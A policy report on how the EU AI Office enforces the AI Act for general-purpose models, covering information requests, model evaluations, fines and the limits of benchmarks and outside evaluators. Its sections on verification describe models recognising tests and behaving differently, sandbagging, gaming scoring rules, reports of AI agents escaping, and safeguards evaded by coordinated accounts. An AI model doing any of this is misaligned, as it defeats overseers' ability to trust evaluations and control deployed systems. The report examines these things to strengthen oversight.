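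The members discuss how to apply the commitments, as well as new research and technology. They may comment on draft guidance, but the AI Office must still hold its formal public consultations. They cannot amend the Code, and their meetings do not make individual clauses more legally binding, although Digital Magazin claims they do. Still, a Signatory that ignored a published interpretation would take a risk, because the AI Office also enforces the Act.

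One objection to the Taskforce is that companies help interpret the rules that apply to them. Carey's criticism that lawmakers leave too much of the definition of risk to providers applies here too. The Taskforce may gather views from outsiders, but researchers and civil society groups do not have the same role as members. Members also learn what the AI Office expects before the public does.

There are still good reasons for the arrangement. Providers know which tests work and which instructions their engineers find ambiguous, and the AI Office would have to ask them anyway. The AI Office publishes a list of participants and has committed to registering the meetings. There is also some evidence against the fear of capture. Several large developers had written marginal-risk clauses into their policies, but in the July discussion the AI Office accepted only a narrow use of them.

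But one discussion is weak evidence. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office has not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe. Companies that want to use these clauses could help shape that method in later meetings, so the published reports should record their arguments as well as the AI Office's conclusion.

### A procedure for a changed rule

Neither the Act nor the Code prescribes what a provider must do when a rule changes. The following procedure is an inference from the Code's requirements for updates, changelogs and records, and no authority has approved it.

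1. **Identify the affected entries.** Find the official text, its legal force and the date from which it applies. Then search the documentation for every source, safeguard and test that depends on the old rule.
2. **Compare the requirements.** Put the old and new wording side by side and write down what the company already does, what is missing and which points are open to interpretation.
3. **Correct.** Change the test, safeguard or document. If the comparison reveals an unacceptable risk, reduce it and assess the model again before proceeding.
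4. **Log.** Record the version, the date, the change and the reason. Keep a copy of the old rule, so that nobody later judges past decisions by the new one.
5. **Notify.** Give the AI Office the updated Framework or Model Report within the Code's deadlines, and tell customers if the change affects their use of the model.

The effort a provider puts into responding to a rule change should depend on the change's legal force. If a delegated act adds an item to Annex XI, the provider must document it. After a Taskforce report, a provider may conclude that its existing measure is enough, but it should still record that conclusion.

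Suppose that in January 2028 the AI Office presents an updated Code that newly requires Signatories to test their safeguards against groups of up to ten coordinated accounts. Larkfield signs on 1 February. Its team finds that the entries for the cyber capabilities of Lark-3 and Lark-4 both depend on the monitor that links customers, while the entry on weak containment does not.

The old Code required safeguards that could withstand deliberate attacks but did not specify a number of accounts, and Larkfield had tested groups of three accounts. With ten accounts, testers obtain working attack code from Lark-4 in 9 of 120 tasks, or 7.5%. The top of the uncertainty range is almost 14%, above the company's 10% limit. The results for Lark-3 are similar. Larkfield can therefore no longer call the risk acceptable, even though neither model has changed.

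The company suspends the full cyber functions for all customers whose owners it has not independently verified. It then trains the monitor to recognise parts of one attack across accounts, even if the accounts share no payment details or network addresses. In new tests, testers succeed in 2 of 120 tasks with each model, and the top of the range falls to about 6%.

In the changelogs of the Framework and both Model Reports, Larkfield now cites the new rule and the failed test, and explains why three accounts had seemed sufficient before. The risk committee approves the updates on 31 March 2028, so the AI Office must receive them by 7 April. Larkfield also writes to tell the customers who lost access which proof of ownership will restore it.

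## How can the AI Office check what a provider says?

Larkfield's updated reports to the AI Office give the company's own account of its models. To check that account, the Office can question the company, request documents and test the models. The Commission can also demand changes, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and impose fines.

| Step | Condition | What the Commission can obtain |
|---|---|---|
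| Technical compliance dialogue | None | Explanations and voluntary documents |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information serves to assess compliance | Documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Earlier answers are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk at Union level; in both cases it first consults the AI Board | Access to the model |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for mitigation, an evaluation must also have raised serious and substantiated concern | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
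| Fine (Article 101) | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had the chance to respond | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission doesn't always have to take these steps in order. To investigate a systemic risk, for example, the AI Office can test a model without first sending a request for information.

### Informal and structured dialogue

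The AI Office has held informal technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not sufficient. The Act has no specific rules for these dialogues, although Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary.

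The AI Office may open a structured dialogue, a more formal conversation, before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. Before an access request, the dialogue covers the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. The Office decides whether to hold a dialogue, so a provider cannot insist on one to delay the next step.

### Requests for information

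Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. For a Signatory, this includes the test logs and reasons for key decisions that the Signatory otherwise keeps in-house.

The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers may do so, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

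Article 91 sets no standard deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure for evaluations and fines, requires the European Commission to consider the interests of everyone concerned when it sets a deadline. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline expires and give reasons. The Commission can refuse if an extension would harm the investigation.

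### Access to the model

If a company reports that its model fails most attack tasks, officials may want to see whether other testers get the same result. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to assess compliance when the answers to requests for information are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level.

The Implementing Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access it allows can go far beyond what a customer sees:

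- **Programming interface:** testers can send the model large numbers of tasks.
- **Internal access:** they can examine versions that only the company's staff use, such as one without safeguards.
- **Parameters (weights):** they can run the model themselves and check whether further training removes its refusals.
- **Source code:** they can read how a filter or monitor works.
- **Hosting infrastructure:** they can check whether the parameters are as secure as the provider claims.
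- **System state:** they can inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the text does not limit it to that. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. For example, a study of political manipulation would rarely justify inspecting the servers.

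The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also require a minimum speed and capacity, because a provider could otherwise formally comply while making large tests impossible. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the testing, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train its model on them. But switching off logs around a model's parameters would also make it harder for the provider to notice if the parameters were stolen.

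### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally selects them through an open call, from which it can build a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically exclude an expert. A strict ban might exclude many of the people who have tested advanced models, although it would be simpler.

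Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and maintain suitable security. The provider can object that an expert lacks independence or another required quality, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert because of such an objection if the provider proves the defect "manifestly and unequivocally".

### Requests for measures

Article 93 contains the Commission's power to correct what it finds. In the wording adopted in 2024, Article 93(1) lets the Commission request that a provider:

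- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level;
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Point (a) covers the general documentation duties and the duty to appoint an authorised representative, but it does not mention Article 55. On this wording, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern before it can demand better mitigation of a systemic risk, even if the provider's documents are poor. A provider relying on this should check the consolidated text, because the July 2026 amendments changed other enforcement provisions in the same chapter of the Act.

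There is a reasonable case for the condition, since officials who have never tested a model could easily prescribe a safeguard that does not work. But it also causes delay, because an evaluation takes time even when the provider's own documents already show that a safeguard has failed.

The structure is also odd, because point (c) has no similar condition. On a literal reading, the Commission would need an evaluation to ask for a better filter but not to have a model withdrawn. The words "necessary and appropriate" and the general principle of proportionality make it unlikely that the Commission could have a model withdrawn when a better filter would be enough.

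The condition matters less than it seems, because a breach of Article 55 can lead directly to a fine. A provider that expects a fine has good reason to improve its safeguards without a formal request.

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make these commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This lets the provider help design the solution and is faster than a contested procedure. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

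Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance law. The Commission must state its exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

### Interim measures

The Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission may then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

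No court has decided whether this power is lawful, and a provider might challenge it. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings but does not mention interim measures. The provider could argue that an implementing regulation may specify how the Commission uses its powers but may not create a new one. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only governs urgent cases.

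### Fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignores a request for information or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

The same maximum fine applies to all four. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for failures to provide information or access, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match the maximum in Article 99(5), which applies when someone misinforms a national authority or a certification body.

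Three percent of a provider's annual turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. For a smaller company, the maximum fine can be much more than 3% of turnover, and Article 101 has no lower ceiling for small firms. But the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account commitments made under Article 93 or in a code of practice, though Article 101 does not specify how much they should reduce a fine.

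Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which in EU law usually accumulate each day until a company complies. The article sets no conditions or amounts for them, so it is doubtful that the Commission can impose them on model providers.

### The provider's defence

The Commission can gather evidence about a provider before it formally opens proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence.

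Once the provider has the findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Normally, only named external lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the complete documents, and they may not share the contents with the company. This protects rivals whose confidential test results are in the file, but it may also prevent the engineers who know the model best from checking evidence against the company.

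The right of access excludes the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel. A provider might therefore never see a panel discussion that led to the investigation, unless the findings refer to it.

A provider must also act to protect its own secrets. The Commission can ask it to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a version of the document that others may read. If the provider does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the provider has one week to object before disclosure.

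The Court of Justice can cancel a fine, reduce it or increase it, so an appeal carries a risk for the provider too.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. The five years start again if the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The limit is ten years in total, plus any time the case spends before the Court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine.

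### Information from outside the company

Officials can request a document only if they suspect it exists. Independent researchers and a provider's employees and customers may know about problems that the provider's reports omit.

Under Article 90, the scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact point at the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission can then use its investigative powers after informing the AI Board, but it does not have to.

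The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The panel must show that the information is necessary and proportionate for its tasks, which include advising the AI Office on systemic risks and evaluation methods.

The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). He supports the Office's testing and evaluation of models. Unlike the panel, he cannot issue an alert under Article 90.

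Three reporting channels opened alongside the new enforcement powers:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the Act |
| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models | Infringements by the providers of those models |
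| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |

To file a complaint, a downstream provider must sign a form and email it, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. It must explain why it qualifies and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged infringement. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.

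A member of the public who finds a dangerous flaw in the model behind a chatbot has no equivalent channel for complaints about the model. They can write to the AI Office, but the Office does not have to treat the letter as a formal complaint.

The Commission promises to treat all these reports confidentially. However, the Implementing Regulation treats anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings as agreeing that the provider may see those documents under its rules on access to the file. Redactions and limits on who may read the documents offer some protection, but a memo that only three people received may still reveal who the whistleblower is. It is safer to ask the AI Office how it will handle the original documents before sending them.

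### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office first used Article 91 within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, which it did not name (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the authorities (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A legal update on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this is too late, because on 26 August *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming the requests. 29 August was a Saturday, and Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that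 weekend, which may explain the confusion.

The requests fell into two groups. According to Mondaq, the first concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second concerned compliance with EU copyright rules and went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office. The total number of recipients is uncertain because Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 companies to the second group alone, while Borak applies it to requests on both subjects.

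Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Virkkunen explained that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Informal talks may thus spare a company a formal request, at least for a time.

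### Does a provider have to answer a "simple request"?

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and must reply only if the Commission issues a formal decision. A provider could therefore conclude that it was free to ignore the letter.

The 2026 amendments make a similar distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described a draft under which providers did not have to answer a simple request but could be fined for supplying distorted data. Mondaq confirms that such a rule now exists for AI systems under Article 75.

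Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider fails to comply. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen also said that requests for information would "become mandatory" once the new powers applied. If the letter cites Article 91 as its legal basis, the provider must answer, whatever the letter's title.

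### What had followed by early December

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the AI Office's initial questions. Further questions about specific incidents followed on 6 November. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, a further sign that it cannot rely on providers' reports alone.

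KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received replies on 24 November. These were probably replies to the second set of questions, since Virkkunen had said earlier that month that the companies had answered the first.

Some headlines called these requests an investigation, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* in October. They were one in a broad sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported from unnamed sources that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

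By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal model evaluation, request for measures or fine under these powers. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the summer's incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

Timing may complicate any such case, because the Hugging Face intrusion happened in July 2026 and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The Implementing Regulation does not make clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for conduct that ended before then. A risk assessment that remained inadequate after that date would be easier to pursue.

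### What the AI Office could ask Larkfield

Larkfield files its final report on the Portuguese attack on 15 February 2027. The AI Office notices that the sample entry on Lark-3's cyber capability, written six months earlier, contained a warning about split tasks and front companies, the two methods the criminals used. The following table lists questions the Office could ask at each step.

| Step | Possible question or demand | What it would test |
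|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Why did the monitor examine each customer separately? | Whether the team had considered an attack through several accounts |
| Request for information | Send the risk committee's papers, the logs of the 120 test tasks and the October billing record | Whether the internal records match the Model Report and the incident report |
| Evaluation | Provide the parameters, the monitor's code and a version without safeguards | Whether independent experts get results similar to Larkfield's |
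| Request for measures | Verify the owners of every customer with full cyber functions, or suspend those functions in the EU | Whether Larkfield can control the weakness that the evaluation found |
| Preliminary findings | Explain why releasing Lark-3 with this monitor was not negligent | Whether there are grounds for a fine |

Larkfield receives a request for information in March and almost misses the deadline because its test logs contain working attack code. Under the Implementing Regulation, a file that contains malware counts as not received, so the AI Office rejects the logs and gives the company time to correct the problem. Larkfield sends a version without the code and offers to show officials the complete logs on an isolated computer.

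The logs match the results in the Model Report, and the Office takes no further step. If independent experts had instead carried out an evaluation and used three unrelated accounts to obtain attack code in 18 of 120 tasks (15%), Larkfield's own figure of 2 in 120 would have looked unreliable. The Commission would then have had strong grounds to request mitigation. Larkfield could have offered to verify the owners of all its customers, and the Commission could have made that commitment binding.

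The warning in the old entry could count both for and against Larkfield. It shows that the company looked for weaknesses and recorded them honestly, but also that the attack was foreseeable. If the Commission found Larkfield negligent and its turnover was €300 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its turnover (€9 million).

The old monitor remained in use until 18 December 2026. The Commission initially has until December 2031 to impose a fine, but the March request moves that deadline to March 2032, and further steps could extend it to December 2036. The Code requires Larkfield to keep its incident documentation for only five years, but its lawyers decide to keep it for ten because the records might be the company's best defence.

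## How far can such checks be trusted?

Larkfield's test logs matched its Model Report. From this, the AI Office could tell that the company had reported its results accurately, but not whether the tests were any good or whether the new monitor would stop the next attack.

### Complete, true and effective

An official who checks a provider's documents may want to know whether they contain everything the rules require, whether a particular claim is true, or whether a correction has worked. The table below gives examples of each.

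| Question | Provider's claim | Evidence that would test it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete? | The report contains all relevant cyber evaluations | A comparison with test logs, computing records and what staff remember | Internal records and interviews |
| Complete? | The report lists every version the company uses itself | The company's register of stored parameters | Internal records |
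| True? | Training took 4 × 10^25 operations | Number and type of chips, running time and electricity use | Data-centre records |
| True? | Without safeguards, the model fails most attack tasks | A new test by experts who choose their own tools and prompts | A version without safeguards, ideally with the option to train it further |
| True? | The model stays within its instructions | Long runs in realistic surroundings | The model's tools and hidden reasoning |
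| Effective? | The new filter stops skilled attackers | The old attack, variations on it and attacks new to the provider | Several ordinary accounts and the filter's code |
| Effective? | The test environment no longer has a route to the internet | An attempt to break out | The hosting infrastructure |

The Commission can demand most of this access under its procedural rules. It also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

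Completeness is usually the easiest thing to check, so an office with few engineers may be tempted to check nothing else. To check a correction, officials need at least one measurement from before the change and one from after it. They also need to test it with new attacks, because a company can easily train a filter to recognise the attack that prompted the correction.

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves.

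### What common benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Anyone with access to a model can repeat the test cheaply, so it is an obvious tool for checking a provider's claims. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether common benchmarks measure the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks that these companies use. MMLU tests academic knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ tests for social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, to see whether it fits the Code better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

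Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, noting which sources each one tests. Prandi and colleagues then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. A question could count towards several sources.

| Questions found | Sources |
|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Hallucination (104,640); discriminatory bias (56,249); unreliable performance (36,258) |
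| 1,000 to 10,000 | Handling of several modalities (9,502); harmful use of capabilities (1,857); lawlessness (1,353) |
| 100 to 999 | Long-term planning (851); misalignment (813); manipulation and deception (642); control of physical systems (277); use of tools (191); adaptive learning (169) |
| 1 to 99 | Offensive cyber skills (31); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear skills (17); power-seeking (15); reasoning about itself (11); autonomous operation (5) |
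| None | Evasion of human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automation of AI research; collusion with other AI; poor coordination with other AI |

Because MMLU is so large, Prandi and colleagues also averaged the shares across the six benchmarks. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The shares for all categories add up to more than 100% because a question could have more than one label.

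Some of the larger question counts overstate what the benchmarks cover. Most questions in the modalities category describe an image in words, so the model never has to process one. Nearly 89,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, even if the model did not know the right one.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the sources under the Code's four specified risks and reported coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The 88.2% figure is misleading because it adds up the labels for hallucination, bias and three other sources, so one question can count more than once. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test manipulation or deception directly.

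### How reliable is the mapping?

Language models can misclassify questions, and their answers depend on how researchers word the instructions. About 22% of the capability labels Gemini assigned did not match the experts' labels, and it missed about 24% of those the experts assigned. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for such errors to explain.

Their sample is too small to confirm this for rare sources. Only about one question in 6,300 concerns offensive cyber skills, so a sample of 597 probably contains none. The good agreement with the experts therefore mainly reflects the common categories. The zeros are still plausible, since multiple-choice questions on general knowledge are unlikely to test whether a model copies itself.

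The choice of benchmarks matters more than the labelling errors. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which they considered less relevant to safety. They also left out the SecureBio tests, although their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. The low count for biological skills is therefore partly due to the selection. The MMLU total of 115,700 also appears to include the practice and training questions distributed with the benchmark, as the test itself has only about 14,000 questions.

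The mapping covers 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code lists 14 and 10. It omits affordances, some of which benchmarks cannot measure, such as whether a company's servers are secure. The study is good evidence that a provider cannot assess systemic risk with general benchmarks alone. It does not show that better tests do not exist, because companies also commission private evaluations, which outsiders can rarely examine, from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

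### Has later work filled the gaps?

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to collect and judge test results. The framework assesses AI agents on their whole course of action, including tool use and recovery from errors, instead of the final answer. It also includes a "meta-evaluation" of whether the test itself is valid, reliable and reproducible.

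Their framework converts each result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and reports eight dimensions separately, so that high capability cannot hide poor safety. Some results override the normal bands. For example, an agent that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets a safety score of 0. A benchmark does not count if contamination is at least 40%, which suggests that the model saw the test during training.

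This would help an official judge the quality of a provider's evidence, but it only partly closes the gaps reported in *Bench-2-CoP*. Raza and colleagues organise existing tests and introduce no new benchmark for sources such as self-replication or collusion. They have also not yet tried the framework in practice. The 20% limit would be far too lenient for some actions, since an agent that shut down a power grid in even 1% of cases would be unacceptable.

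### A failed attempt proves little

Test results that suggest a model lacks a dangerous capability are harder to trust than results that show it has one. A tester who gets a model to write working attack code has shown that the model can do so. If the attempt fails, the model may lack the capability, or the tester may have used poor prompts, the wrong tools or too little computing power, a problem known as under-elicitation.

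The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, a tester has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success in 20 attempts and an over 99% chance in 100. An attacker who needs only one success can keep trying. Gardhouse and colleagues cite March 2026 work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger evaluation budgets.

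### Models that recognise a test

Putting more effort into testing does not solve the problem if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which reports an experiment in training models not to act covertly against their instructions. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test.

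A model that tries to work out how it is scored, as METR believes the Hugging Face agents did, can raise its result without getting better at the task. A model can also lower its result by concealing its skills.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that such reasoning had become less useful for monitoring its newer models. A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Realistic tasks and comparisons with real use can help, though a test that involved real victims would be unacceptable.

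### One model, three results

People who agree on what happened in a test may still disagree on how to score it. In June 2026, METR estimated how long skilled humans take to do tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four months, that difference equals roughly 18 months of progress. If a company set a risk tier at 40 hours, it could place the same model above or below that tier by changing the rule.

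A scoring rule might determine whether a run counts as a success if the model reached its goal by a forbidden shortcut. Counting it as a failure makes sense in a study of useful work but may be wrong in a study of cyber risk, because a criminal would not care that the shortcut was forbidden. A provider should therefore choose the rule before testing, explain why it suits the risk and report the results under plausible alternative rules.

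### The Code's standards for an evaluation

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations to meet three standards:

- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate within the test. A Signatory can support this with enough tasks, repeated runs under varied conditions and measures to keep test questions out of the training data.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The Signatory can document how the test differs from real use.
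- **Reproducibility:** others get consistent results with the same data, methods and code. Giving the AI Office these materials securely is one way to show this.

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation and deception, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision to proceed depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. It must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective.

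Under Appendix 3.4, an evaluator's expertise might consist of a relevant doctorate, a published and widely used test method, or three years of work in the field. The team must have access, as appropriate, to the model's internal calculations, its hidden reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also needs enough computing power, and engineers who can find software errors or refusals that artificially lower the model's scores.

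These standards should prevent many bad tests. They protect less well against models that recognise tests, because a company can apply the best known techniques and still not know whether the model changed its behaviour during the test. The Code also lets the evaluator choose the scoring rule, so two careful teams could both meet the appendix's requirements and report very different results.

### Who chooses the outside evaluator?

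Appendix 3.5 requires Signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model as well. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, maintain suitable security, and agree to protect any confidential information they need.

A Signatory whose model is not exempt as similarly safe or safer may still proceed without outsiders if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find qualified ones. It must then account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

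This exception is sensible as long as few organisations can test advanced models. But the company sets the fee, the schedule and the level of access it offers. If qualified evaluators decline because they would have only three days with a filtered model, the company has not shown that no qualified evaluators exist. The AI Office should ask for the terms of the offer as well as proof of the search. The Code also does not specify how much wider the safety margin must be without an outside test.

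The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory. The evaluator must also be free from the Signatory's control when reaching conclusions. A single fee would probably not make an evaluator dependent, but a fee that provided half its annual income might. The Code sets no limit on such fees. The Commission's rules for its own experts are more specific about past contracts.

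Even an honest evaluator's findings depend on the provider's choices. The provider can pick a firm known for mild conclusions or limit what a stricter firm may examine. OpenAI set such a limit when it asked METR and Redwood Research to study only one week of the Hugging Face case.

The AI Office can see such limits only afterwards, in the Model Report. Evaluators would be more independent if the Office assigned them from an approved list and providers paid into a common fund. The Office would then also be responsible for poor choices.

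The two companies at the centre of the summer's incidents have promised to go further than the Code requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

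An evaluator inside the company could observe training and internal tests that someone arriving shortly before a release would miss. But an evaluator who works beside the company's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions. The value of the promise will depend on who selects the evaluators, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can report concerns to the AI Office without the company's permission.

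### The AI Office's staff and equipment

The AI Office could test models itself instead of relying on an evaluator chosen by the provider. It had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team.

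Other sources give different figures. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the evaluation unit, a small difference that could be due to the date. In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express put the whole office at around 125, but that may be out of date because the same figure was reported in late 2025. The figure of 145 is more convincing because it comes from the Commission, which breaks it down by team.

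The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. McNeil describes them as an expansion already under way, but according to Soares they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the safety team, it would have 76 people. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended 100 for that team and 200 for implementing the whole Act.

Recruitment is difficult even when the posts exist. Gardhouse and colleagues describe slow procedures and pressure to balance staff across member states. They also compare basic annual pay for senior technical roles:

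| Employer | Basic pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

The EU cannot realistically match the companies. The gap with the British institute is more worrying, because it is also a public body. METR has about 30 employees and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, while the AI Office's safety team has only slightly more people to cover biological weapons, manipulation and much else.

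Testers also need computing power. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would obtain what it needs. Without enough computing power, the Office might run fewer attempts than a well-funded attacker could and so underestimate what a model can do.

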